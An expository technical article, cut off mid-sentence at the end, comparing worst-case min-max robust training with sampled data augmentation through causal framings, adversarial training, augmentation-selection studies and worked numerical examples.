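# Replacing worst-case robust training with sampled data augmentation, and searching for the augmentations

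## What does worst-case robust training ask for, and why is it hard?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them, and then applies the model to new inputs. Ordinary training makes the average error on the training examples small. Worst-case robust training is stricter. Someone first fixes a set of circumstances in which the model may have to work, and training then makes the error small in the least favourable of them. This means minimising a maximum error (a "min-max" problem), which is hard both to state and to solve. An easier and very common practice is to transform the training examples at random, such as by rotating or shifting images, and minimise the average error on the transformed copies. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, present this practice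 as an approximation to the min-max problem.

### A low average and a bad room

Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label and $P(X,Y)$ for the distribution that produces them. The standard recipe, empirical risk minimisation, picks from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models (all the weight settings of one neural network, say) the model $g$ with the lowest average loss on a sample:

$$g^{*}=\operatorname*{argmin}_{g\in\mathcal{H}}\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{P(X,Y)}\left[\mathrm{loss}(Y,g(X))\right]$$

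The loss is a number that grows as the prediction $g(X)$ gets worse, and the hat on $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ marks an average over the finite sample. If future examples are independent draws from the same $P$, suitable algorithms converge to the lowest achievable risk as the sample grows. This theoretical guarantee does not extend to any other distribution.

Schölkopf and colleagues motivate the problem with a set of rooms, each with its own images of objects. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 90% of the training photographs come from kitchens and 10% from bedrooms, and that a model errs on 2% of the kitchen images and 50% of the bedroom images. Its average error is only 6.8%, but the model is close to useless for someone who only photographs things in bedrooms. If the training set had no bedroom images, the average would be even lower and would not measure the model's error on bedrooms.

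In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) ran something close to this experiment. They paid online workers to photograph household objects at home, and chose the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), the viewpoint (three options) and the object's rotation (50 options) at random. Six image classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, lost 40–45% in performance on the new images. Rooms and poses don't account for all of that loss. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that accuracy rises by roughly 20–30% when the models receive images cropped to the object instead of the whole scene. An earlier reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), estimates that even a 30% gain leaves a gap of at least 15% from performance on ImageNet.

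Those classifiers are old, but newer ones still lose accuracy when images change in ordinary ways. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a filter imitating blurry glass cuts ImageNet accuracy by 9.4% for a classifier built on CLIP, a large model pre-trained on images and their captions.

### Environments as interventions

To say which other distributions matter, Schölkopf and colleagues use the structural causal model, which writes each variable as an assignment:

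$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{PA}_i$ ("parents") are the direct causes of the variable, $U_i$ is random noise, independent of the other noise terms, and the function $f_i$ is the mechanism that turns causes into effect. For the photographs, the room, the object, its pose and the lighting might each have their own assignment, and the pixels would be a function of all four. An intervention changes one or more of these mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. It can set a variable to a fixed value (room := bedroom) or alter a function or a noise term (making the lamps dimmer on average). The altered model generates a new distribution of the data, called the interventional distribution.

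An environment is a set of circumstances, such as a place, time, device or experimental condition, that gives the data its own distribution. In this framework, every environment corresponds to an intervention on some mechanism. The intervention can be unintentional, such as a drift in people's tastes over the years.

The framing restricts what may change between distributions. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but temperature depends on altitude in about the same way in both countries because the same physics produces the relationship. Some such restriction is necessary. If the permitted distributions included one in which every mug is labeled "mug" and another in which every mug is labeled "spoon", no model could do well on both.

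### The min-max problem

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the causal graph, the diagram of which variable feeds into which, and let $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{G}}$ be a set of interventional distributions over it. The worst-case risk of a model $g$ is then

$$R^{OOD}_{\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{G}}}(g)=\max_{P^{\dagger}\in\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{G}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P^{\dagger}(X,Y)}\left[\mathrm{loss}(Y,g(X))\right]$$

$P^{\dagger}$ is one candidate distribution, the expectation is the model's true average loss under it, and the maximum picks out the candidate where that loss is largest. The superscript stands for "out of distribution". Nobody can minimise this quantity directly, because data exist for only some of the candidates. Training therefore uses a subset $\mathcal{E}\subset\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{G}}$ of available environments, and sample averages in place of true ones:

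$$\min_{g\in\mathcal{H}}\ \max_{P^{\dagger}\in\mathcal{E}}\ \hat{R}(g;P^{\dagger})$$

Here $\hat{R}(g;P^{\dagger})$ is the average loss of $g$ on the sample from the environment $P^{\dagger}$.

In the example of the invented rooms, suppose a second model errs on 10% of the kitchen images and 10% of the bedroom images. The original model is better under empirical risk minimisation because its average error is lower (6.8% against 10%), but the second is better under the min-max criterion because its error in its worst room is lower (10% against 50%).

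Statisticians have studied the same problem in simpler settings. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) considers how to predict well in every environment of a large set using data from far fewer of them. It connects this problem to causality, since in a linear model with squared loss, the causal coefficients are the solution to a certain worst-case problem.

### Specifying the interventions

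The min-max problem requires a causal model and a set of interventions on it, and image datasets come with neither. Pixels are poor causal variables because a finger knocking over a cube changes many of them at once, and a change of camera angle may change all of them. Schölkopf and colleagues consider recovering better variables (objects, positions, lighting) from raw images an open problem.

One way round this is to ignore causes and protect against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. According to *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), this approach ignores the structure of the shifts and can yield overly conservative predictions, especially in high dimensions. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that a min-max solution for one set of interventions may do worse than the causal function on test distributions that come from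 another set. According to the same paper, the min-max solution can do better than the causal function when there is reason to believe that the test interventions do not go much beyond the specified ones. The choice of set therefore matters a great deal, and the optimisation cannot show whether it is right.

### Solving the inner maximum at every update

With only a few environments, the maximum is easy to find by measuring the loss in each and taking the largest. But combining factors multiplies the number of environments. ObjectNet's four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 settings, and any update to the model may change which one is worst, so an exact method would have to re-evaluate all 600 after each update. If a factor is continuous, like brightness, the settings can't all be listed.

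Adversarial training is the direct way to tackle a min-max problem of this kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it for tiny changes to pixels that make a classifier fail:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $L_{\theta}$ its loss, $P$ the data distribution and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed perturbations $\delta$, commonly all those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, every image gets its own worst perturbation, whereas in the min-max over environments the maximum is taken over whole distributions. For a given set of perturbations, using the worst one for each image is at least as demanding as applying the single worst one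 to all images.

The inner search is projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, projects the result back into the allowed set, and repeats. The outer step then updates $\theta$ on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data.

Gradient steps aren't generally guaranteed to solve either problem, since the outer one is non-convex and the inner one non-concave, so they can stop at a local optimum. In practice, the inner problem was more tractable than expected. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found local maxima with very similar losses, though isolated higher ones could exist. Their best networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on small colour photographs against the strongest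 attacks they tried. The networks also had to be considerably larger than ordinary classification requires.

Worst-case robust training requires a lot of computation. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) criticizes effective methods for running several inner steps within every outer update. A ten-step search needs ten extra gradient computations per update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The search also relies on gradients with respect to the input. These gradients suit an adversary who edits pixels, but Schölkopf and colleagues are concerned with natural interventions, and no sequence of small pixel changes obviously turns a kitchen into a bedroom.

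### Environments that nobody observed

Suppose someone has specified the interventions and can solve the maximum exactly. If the available environments $\mathcal{E}$ still miss some of the possible ones, the additional error can be arbitrarily large. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, have an example small enough to check by hand:

$$X_1\leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

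Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$, using data from two environments, $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Since $X_2$ is nearly a copy of $Y$, a predictor that relies on it does very well in both. The linear min-max solution is the best fit for the noisier environment, $\hat{Y}=\tfrac{1}{21}X_1+\tfrac{20}{21}X_2$. Its mean squared error there is about 0.95, compared with 20 for the causal predictor, $\hat{Y}=X_1$.

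Suppose a new environment fixes $X_2$ at one million. The min-max predictor is then off by about 950,000, for a squared error of around $9\times10^{11}$, and this error grows without bound as $X_2$ increases. The causal predictor's error stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a min-max solution over the training environments is a stationary point of some weighted average of their losses. Minimizing the maximum loss can therefore reweight the training environments, but it adds no information about the missing ones. Whether accepting an error of 20 instead of 0.95 is sensible depends on how likely $X_2$ is to be disturbed, which can't be estimated from the two environments' data.

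In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) reach a similarly bleak result for learners that have labelled training data but only unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. Even if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, success is guaranteed only if the two input distributions are similar and some candidate classifier has a low error on both.

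Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that training a bigger model on more varied data often gives better benchmark results in the short term. But we have to assume that the data are varied enough, and nobody can test that in advance.

### Sampling transformations instead

Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of examples, usually with their original labels. A photograph of a mug still shows a mug after being rotated by ten degrees, shifted a few pixels or flipped left to right, so each transformed copy adds a training example that nobody has to label.

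An augmentation policy is a rule for drawing such transformations at random. It usually consists of several sub-policies, each a short sequence of operations that have their own probabilities and magnitudes. For example, a sub-policy might rotate the image by 20 degrees with probability 0.7, then raise its brightness by 30% with probability 0.4. Whenever training reaches the mug, the program applies a randomly chosen sub-policy. If it chooses this one and the two draws are independent, the mug is rotated and brightened 28% of the time, only rotated 42%, only brightened 12%, and unchanged 18%.

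Schölkopf and colleagues regard these transformations as artificial interventions, and the choice of them as a statement of what the model should be robust to. Their proposal is to give up the maximum over $\mathcal{E}$, draw samples from the interventional distributions, and minimise an average over the augmented images on a well-chosen subset. They do not write out a formula, but with $t$ for a transformation and $\pi$ for the policy that draws it, the objective amounts to

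$$\min_{g\in\mathcal{H}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{loss}(y,g(t(x)))\right]$$

The quantity being minimized is the augmented expected risk. Minimizing it takes one random draw per image instead of an inner search, so each update needs about as much computation as in ordinary training.

The proposal is a single sentence, and its parts rest on earlier work. For the average over a chosen subset, it cites a 1997 paper by Burges and Schölkopf on support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. For finding the augmentations by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), it cites *AutoAugment* (2019) by Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues. For density matching, which chooses augmentations so that the augmented data resemble the original data, it cites *Fast AutoAugment* (2019) by Lim, Kim and colleagues. The proposal comes with no bound on the distance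 between the average and the maximum.

Schölkopf and colleagues describe the subset as "suitably chosen", which leaves the problem of specifying the interventions. Someone still has to list the operations, and no rotation or change of brightness turns a kitchen into a bedroom. Density matching seems especially awkward here because it favors augmented images that resemble the original data, when the aim is to find environments that the original data lack.

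## When does transforming a training example amount to an intervention?

An intervention changes the process that produces an image, for example by moving a mug to another room before photographing it. Transforming the pixels of an existing photograph amounts to an intervention only if the altered process could have produced the transformed image with the same label. The transformation must therefore change only features that do not determine the label.

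Shifting a photograph of a mug by a few pixels meets this condition, apart from a thin strip at the border, because the camera could have pointed slightly elsewhere. Rotating a handwritten digit may not meet it. Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Not Just Pretty Pictures* that a rotation of more than 90 degrees can swap a 6 and a 9. The training set then contains what looks like an upright 9 labelled "6". Whether an operation is valid depends on the task, so changing the hue is harmless for mugs but ruins the examples for a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

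The common description of augmentations as "label-preserving" is too weak. A photograph of a horse turned on its side still shows a horse, but in one experiment described below, randomly rotating such pictures sharply reduced accuracy.

### Features of the environment and features of the label

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, make the condition precise with a causal graph. In their example of cows and camels, the environment $d$ (they call it a domain) is the landscape and the label $y$ is the animal. A hidden common cause $c$, such as the country where someone took the picture, influences both: Switzerland has more cows than camels and more pasture than desert. The landscape causes some features of the image, $h_d$, such as the colour of the ground. The animal causes others, $h_y$, such as its shape. The image is a function of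 the two:

$$x := f_X(h_d, h_y)$$

Green ground predicts "cow" in the training data because the two share a common cause. An ordinary classifier will probably rely on the green ground and then misclassify a cow in a desert.

Moving cows into deserts would be an intervention on $d$. It would cut the link from $c$ to the landscape, which would then carry no information about the animal. Spreading sand on a pasture would be an intervention on $h_d$. Both have to happen before anyone takes the photograph. Augmentation happens afterwards, and it can replace the intervention if every transformation $t$ that the policy may draw has a matching intervention on $h_d$:

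$$t\bigl(f_X(h_d,h_y)\bigr)=f_X\bigl(\mathrm{do}(h_d),\,h_y\bigr)$$

On the left, the process makes the image and the program then transforms it. On the right, the environment's features change first, and the process then makes the image from the changed features and the same $h_y$. Ilse and colleagues call this property intervention-augmentation equivariance.

Whether swapping the pixels of a two-pixel image amounts to an intervention on the environment depends on how the label affects each pixel. Suppose the environment contributes $a$ to the first pixel and $b$ to the second, and the label adds $y$ to both, so that $x=(a+y,\ b+y)$. Swapping the pixels gives $(b+y,\ a+y)$, which is the image the process would have made with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Now suppose the label adds $y$ to the first pixel and subtracts it from the second. Swapping then gives $(b-y,\ a+y)$, which is an image of the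 opposite label, just as rotating a 6 can produce a 9.

These interventions randomise $h_d$. Setting $h_d$ to one fixed value would also break its link with the label, but the program would first have to work out the current value in each image. Ilse and colleagues use this difference to explain why random colour changes worked better than normalising all the colours on tissue images from nine laboratories, which stain and scan their samples differently. Normalising requires an estimate of each image's original colour distribution.

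### Choosing transformations with a domain classifier

Nobody can check the equation directly, because $h_d$ and $h_y$ are not observed separately. Ilse and colleagues propose an indirect measure, based on the idea that a good operation destroys the information about the environment. They take ten operations (brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and vertical and horizontal flips) and split the data from the training environments into a training and a validation part. For each operation, they train a classifier to predict the environment from the transformed images and record its accuracy on the validation part. They select the operation with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any other within one standard error of it.

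The domain classifier never uses the labels, so the rule cannot detect when a transformation removes the label's features. Painting every image black would hide the environment perfectly but would also erase those features. Ilse and colleagues avoid such cases by limiting the strength of each operation beforehand, so protecting the label's features still depends on prior knowledge.

Their first dataset is synthetic and tests the condition directly. Each example has five features that the environment causes and five that the target causes, and the augmentation adds noise between −10 and 10 to some of them. In the test data, the environment is no longer related to the target. Linear regression with noise on all five environment features did as well as regression that used only the target's features. Adding noise to the target's features as well raised the error, but it stayed below that of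 regression without augmentation as long as at least three environment features also received noise. An augmentation that violates the condition can therefore still help if it removes more of the misleading signal than of the useful one.

The other three datasets contain images. Rotated MNIST has handwritten digits rotated by 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, with one angle held out for testing. In Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed, the label is whether a digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. PACS has seven object classes in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), again with one style held out. The table gives the accuracy in the held-out environments, averaged where there are several.

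| Dataset | Operations selected | No augmentation | Selected operations | All ten operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | hue, translation | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The selected operations gave higher averages than every other method compared, though the best of the others came close on PACS, at 73.4%. The gain on PACS came mostly from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. Sketches have no colour, and a model trained on randomly coloured pictures has learned to classify images without using colour. The score on Colored MNIST is close to 75%, which is what a model that recognised every digit by its shape would reach, because some labels are flipped.

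Using all ten operations was worse than using none on Rotated MNIST and PACS. Ilse and colleagues suggest that some combinations destroy features that the label causes. They also found that certain single operations do severe damage, such as rotation on PACS, where animals and people are usually upright and a model can use their orientation.

These results support the condition better than they support the selection rule. The choice was clear on Rotated MNIST, where rotation lowered the domain classifier's accuracy to 64.7% and every other operation left it above 88%. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.5% under all ten operations, which is chance level for two environments. Hue and translation beat rotation by about 0.002 percentage points, less than rotation's standard error. On PACS, accuracy was between 96% and 97% under all ten operations, so none of them hid the pictures'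 style. Brightness was exactly at the cut-off, and the horizontal flip missed it by 0.08 points.

The rotations in the first experiment covered all angles, so they also violated the condition for 6s and 9s. These make up about a fifth of the digits, and a classifier that had to guess between them would add around ten percentage points to the error. The total error was 4.1%, so handwritten 6s and 9s presumably differ by more than a rotation.

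### Augmentation in a confounded regression

In the graph of cows and camels, the label causes the image. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, study a model in which the input $X$ causes the outcome $Y$:

$$X:=\tau(Y,C,N_X),\qquad Y:=f(X)+\epsilon(C)+N_Y$$

Here $\tau$ is the mechanism that produces the input, $f$ is the outcome function, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are independent noise, and $C$ is a hidden confounder, meaning a common cause of $X$ and $Y$. ($Y$ appears in the first equation because the model allows feedback, provided the system settles into a unique equilibrium.) One of their datasets comes from a physical setup in which a screen shows tiny images, a webcam records them as $X$, and a light sensor gives a voltage $Y$. A hidden variable controls two lamps, one shining on the webcam and one on the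 sensor.

The aim is to recover $f$, but ordinary regression attributes part of the lamps' effect to the image, and more data does not correct this confounding bias. Recovering $f$ also matters for the min-max problem because, within the range of inputs seen in training, $f$ has the smallest worst-case risk over all interventions that set $X$ independently of $C$.

Akbar and colleagues require the augmentation to leave the outcome function unchanged: $f(t(x))=f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every transformation $t$ in use. Under this condition, augmenting the data gives the same joint distribution of inputs, outcomes, transformations and confounders as intervening on the process that generates it. Augmentation replaces a generated $X$ with $t(X)$ and keeps the old $Y$. The intervention changes the mechanism for the input to $t(\tau(\cdot))$, so the outcome becomes $f(t(X))+\epsilon(C)+N_Y$.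 Since $f(t(X))=f(X)$, this is the same $Y$ that augmentation keeps. If $f$ did depend on the transformation, the intervention would produce a new outcome, and the augmented example would have the wrong one.

The second procedure is a soft intervention, the kind that alters a mechanism instead of fixing a value. $C$ still influences the input, so some confounding can remain. How much remains depends on where the augmentation acts, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Let $X_1$, $C$ and $N_2$ be independent with variance 1, and let

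$$X_2:=C+N_2,\qquad Y:=X_1+C$$

$X_2$ does not affect the outcome, but it carries information about $C$, so ordinary regression gives it a coefficient of $\tfrac12$ instead of the causal value, 0. Adding random noise to $X_2$ is a valid augmentation. With noise of variance 8, the coefficient falls to $\tfrac{1}{2+8}=0.1$. The squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.82 on undisturbed data, but falls from 1.5 to 1.02 if someone sets $X_2$ independently of $C$ while keeping its original variance.

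Suppose instead that the confounder acts through the first input, so that $X_1:=C+N_1$ and $X_2$ is pure noise. Regression then gives $X_1$ a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1. Adding noise to $X_2$ is still valid but makes no difference, and adding noise to $X_1$ is not allowed because the outcome depends on $X_1$.

Akbar and colleagues prove the general version for linear models with Gaussian variables and infinite data. They measure causal excess risk, the extra error of an estimate compared with $f$ when the inputs are set by intervention. Regression with an outcome-invariant augmentation never has a higher causal excess risk than ordinary regression. Its risk is strictly lower unless the augmentation moves the input only in directions orthogonal to those in which the input varies with the confounded part of the outcome.

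On this basis they advise practitioners to use such augmentations generously, and even suggest applying every available one in the hope that some will alter the misleading features. This advice seems to conflict with the worse results that Ilse and colleagues saw when they used all ten operations. However, the theorem covers only exact invariance, and its guarantee of closeness to $f$ does not extend to accuracy in a new environment where an old cue still works. In PACS, the animals in the held-out style are also mostly upright, so a model that can no longer use orientation has lost a helpful cue.

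### Treating the augmentation parameters as instruments

Economists and statisticians often deal with hidden confounders by using an instrumental variable, a source of variation in the input that is unrelated to the confounder and affects the outcome only through the input. For example, a change in consumer tastes shifts the demand for a good, which helps estimate the effect of demand on its price. The standard method first predicts the input from the instrument, then regresses the outcome on those predictions.

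The random parameters of an augmentation, such as an angle or a noise vector, have most of these properties. A program draws them independently of everything else, and they change the input. But the outcome function is invariant to them, so they carry no information about the outcome, and the standard method no longer has a unique solution. In the example with noise on $X_2$, the method would correctly set the coefficient of $X_2$ to zero but leave the coefficient of $X_1$ undetermined.

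Akbar and colleagues call such variables "IV-like" and add the ordinary prediction error back in, with a weight $\alpha>0$:

$$R_{\mathrm{IVL}}(w)=R_{\mathrm{IV}}(w)+\alpha\,R_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w)$$

$R_{\mathrm{IV}}$ is the error of the instrumental-variable method, $R_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is the ordinary expected loss on the augmented data, and $w$ is the vector of coefficients. Suppose the augmentation adds $\Gamma a$ to the input, where $a$ is a random vector with mean zero and the matrix $\Gamma$ confines the shift to directions that $f$ ignores. With centred variables and squared loss, minimising $R_{\mathrm{IVL}}$ is the same as minimising

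$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-w^{\top}X)^2\bigr]+\Bigl(1+\frac1\alpha\Bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w^{\top}\Gamma a)^2\bigr]$$

The first term is the error on the original data, and the second measures how much the augmentation moves the predictions. An adversary who applies one fixed shift $\Gamma a^{*}$ to every input adds $(w^{\top}\Gamma a^{*})^2$ to the error. If the adversary may choose any $a^{*}$ within $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$ standard deviations of the random draws, the largest addition equals the second term. The solution therefore minimizes the worst-case error over that set of shifts, even though training uses only random draws. With $\alpha=0.1$, the limit is about 3.3 standard deviations, and the coefficient of $X_2$ in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.011.

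Ordinary augmentation minimises the same expression with a factor of 1 in place of $1+1/\alpha$, so in this linear setting the worst-case version gives the same answer as ordinary augmentation with stronger noise. The equivalence depends on the linear model and the squared loss, and nothing comparable holds for neural networks in general.

In theory, this method's causal excess risk is never higher than ordinary augmentation's, and it is strictly lower under the same condition on directions as before. This result also assumes linear models and infinite data. Akbar and colleagues tested the method on finite samples, keeping the augmented dataset the same size as the original so that extra examples could not explain any gain. They scored each estimate from 0 (the causal solution) to 1 (pure confounding).

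In simulations with 32 input variables and 2,048 samples, ordinary regression got worse as confounding increased. Augmentation came closer to the causal solution, and the IV-like regression came closer still. An intermediate $\alpha$ worked best, whereas with infinite data a smaller $\alpha$ is always better. When the augmentation was very weak or very strong, the IV-like regression had little advantage over ordinary augmentation. The simulation built the augmentation from the true $f$, which nobody knows in practice. The results were similar when it used only a random part of the directions that $f$ ignores.

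The results on the webcam and light-sensor data are more mixed. Across 12 datasets, ordinary regression averaged a score of 0.83, where lower is better. Augmentation with Gaussian noise reduced this to 0.71, and the three versions of the IV-like regression, which differ in how they choose $\alpha$, reached 0.64 to 0.66. With randomly permuted pixels, however, ordinary augmentation scored 0.51 and the IV-like versions 0.53 to 0.54. With rotations and flips the two methods were practically equal. Akbar and colleagues conclude that their regression dominates ordinary augmentation, but none of its scores was significantly better by their own criterion, which requires a gap larger than the standard error. By that criterion, augmentation was significantly better than no augmentation for every type they tried.

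The Colored MNIST experiment used a neural network, which the theory does not cover. Small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position improved accuracy substantially, and the IV-like version with $\alpha$ chosen by cross-validation had the best average.

### Separating content from style

So far someone has had to say which features belong to the label. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) ask what a network learns from augmentations when it has no labels. In this type of self-supervised learning, the program makes two versions of each image, and the network learns to represent them with similar lists of numbers.

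They assume that hidden variables generate each image and fall into two blocks: content $c$, which no augmentation changes, and style $s$, which augmentations may change. Content may influence style, but style does not influence content. An augmented image is then a counterfactual, the same picture as it would have been if the mechanism behind its style had been different and all else equal. The training objective for the network $g$ is

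$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2\bigr]-H(g(x))$$

where $\tilde x$ is the augmented version of $x$ and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the representations are. The first term penalises any dependence on style, since style differs between the two versions. The second rewards the network for keeping as much information as possible, and content is all that remains. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the minimiser contains all of the content and none of the style. The proof needs smooth, invertible image generation, continuous hidden variables, a positive chance for every style variable to change, infinite data and a perfect optimum.

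They then rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours, and compared two ways of making the second version of each image. When they changed the hidden variables directly (the hues, positions or rotations), a simple classifier could identify the object's class from the learned representation with 100% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when they applied a single operation to the finished image. Colour distortion gave 42%, image rotation 33%, and small crops 14%, which is about chance for seven classes. Combining colour distortion with crops raised accuracy to between 97% and 100%.

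The difference arises partly because an operation on pixels rarely changes only one hidden variable. Rotating the whole image, for instance, changes the object's position as well as its orientation. Colour distortion also produces colour combinations that the original process never could, and the network may then treat some accidental regularity as content.

Content is defined as whatever the chosen augmentations leave unchanged, so the method does not discover which features matter for a later task. If the augmentations include colour distortion, the network discards colour, even if the representation will later be used to judge whether tomatoes are ripe. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn about this problem, particularly in medical imaging.

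### Interventions from text-to-image generators

None of the operations above could change a kitchen into a bedroom. Text-to-image generators, which produce or edit pictures from a written description, can at least attempt it. Yuan and colleagues used one, Stable Diffusion, to edit training images with prompts such as "a sketch of an elephant". They kept the original labels, added the edited images to the training set and trained ordinary classifiers on the mixture.

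In their main test, they trained a classifier on one environment and tested it on several others, using four image collections that included PACS and the larger DomainNet. With the simplest prompts, the edited images raised average accuracy by 5% over the strongest conventional augmentation, which was only 1.1% better than no augmentation. On DomainNet, conventional methods hardly improved accuracy, while the edited images improved it by 5.48%. The edited images beat every conventional method with all four ways of writing the prompts.

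The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because the prompts name or describe the test environments and so provide information that a random rotation does not. The generator was also trained on a huge collection of web images, which may include many sketches and paintings. Yuan and colleagues found that retrieving images from that collection was competitive with generating them in several cases. Part of the gain may therefore come from additional data about the target environments rather than from accurate interventions. The procedure also does not guarantee that an edit changes only the environment. A generator prompted to put a camel in a green pasture may alter the camel too, and filtering the images after generation did not consistently help.

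## What is lost when the maximum is replaced by an expectation?

Even if every transformation in a policy amounts to an intervention, training on random draws from the policy has a different objective from worst-case training. Let

$$R_t(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\mathrm{loss}(y,g(t(x)))\right]$$

be the expected loss of a model $g$ when the same transformation $t$ acts on every input. If the policy draws $t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{T}$ with probability $\pi(t)$, the two problems are

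$$\min_g\ \sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\pi(t)\,R_t(g)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_g\ \max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\ R_t(g)$$

The sum is the augmented expected risk. Averages over environments have the same form. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, the overall training risk is the sum of the risks in each environment, weighted by the probability that a data point comes from that environment.

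### How far the average can fall below the maximum

The average never exceeds the maximum. Every $R_t(g)$ is at most as large as the largest one, and the probabilities add up to one, so

$$\sum_{t}\pi(t)\,R_t(g)\ \le\ \sum_t \pi(t)\,\max_{s\in\mathcal{T}}R_s(g)\ =\ \max_{s\in\mathcal{T}}R_s(g)$$

The expected loss never exceeds the maximum loss, and the two are equal only if every transformation with a positive probability has the largest loss. The worst case is therefore at least as high as the average, but it can be high even when the average is low.

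If the loss cannot be negative, $R_t(g)$ is at most the average loss divided by $\pi(t)$, because the average includes the term $\pi(t)R_t(g)$. A transformation that the policy draws half the time has at most twice the average loss, but one with a probability of 0.001 can have up to a thousand times the average. Combining operations easily produces even smaller probabilities. If a policy applies each of five operations independently with probability 0.1, it applies all five together about once in 100,000 draws. If it draws a rotation angle from a continuous range, each angle has probability zero, so this argument gives no limit.

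### Gradients from random draws

The average is popular because it is easy to minimise. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the model $g_\theta$. Under mild conditions, the gradient of an expectation is the expectation of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{loss}(y,g_\theta(t(x)))\right]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\left[\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{loss}(y,g_\theta(t(x)))\right]$$

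A program can draw one example and one transformation, compute the gradient for that pair, and take a small step. This gradient is noisy but unbiased, meaning its expected value is the exact gradient of the augmented expected risk. Over many small steps, the noise largely cancels.

This doesn't work for the maximum. Its gradient is the gradient of the loss under whichever transformation $t$ is currently the worst, and a random draw picks $t$ only with probability $\pi(t)$. Trying a few random transformations and keeping the largest loss doesn't remove the problem, because the largest loss among those few can be well below the largest overall.

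Even the exact average often cannot be computed. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, point out that the transformations may form a continuous range, like rotations, or be too numerous to list, like the orderings of a set. The usual substitute is to apply a finite number of random transformations to each example. This adds a sampling error, which shrinks as more transformations are sampled.

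### An example with two environments

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$. Its loss is $\theta^2$ in environment A, which has probability 0.9, and $(\theta-1)^2$ in environment B, which has probability 0.1. The average loss is

$$0.9\,\theta^2+0.1\,(\theta-1)^2=(\theta-0.1)^2+0.09$$

The average loss is smallest at $\theta=0.1$, where the loss is 0.01 in A and 0.81 in B. The larger of the two losses is smallest at $\theta=0.5$, where both equal 0.25. The min-max solution thus reduces the worst loss from 0.81 to 0.25 but raises the average loss from 0.09 to 0.25.

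Training can even move in opposite directions under the two objectives. At $\theta=0.3$, the gradient is 0.6 in A and −1.4 in B. With random draws, the expected gradient is $0.9\times0.6-0.1\times1.4=0.4$, so gradient descent lowers $\theta$ towards 0.1. But B has the larger loss (0.49 against 0.09), so the gradient of the maximum is −1.4, and descent raises $\theta$ towards 0.5.

Now suppose the program draws B with some other probability $q$. The solution is then $\theta=q$:

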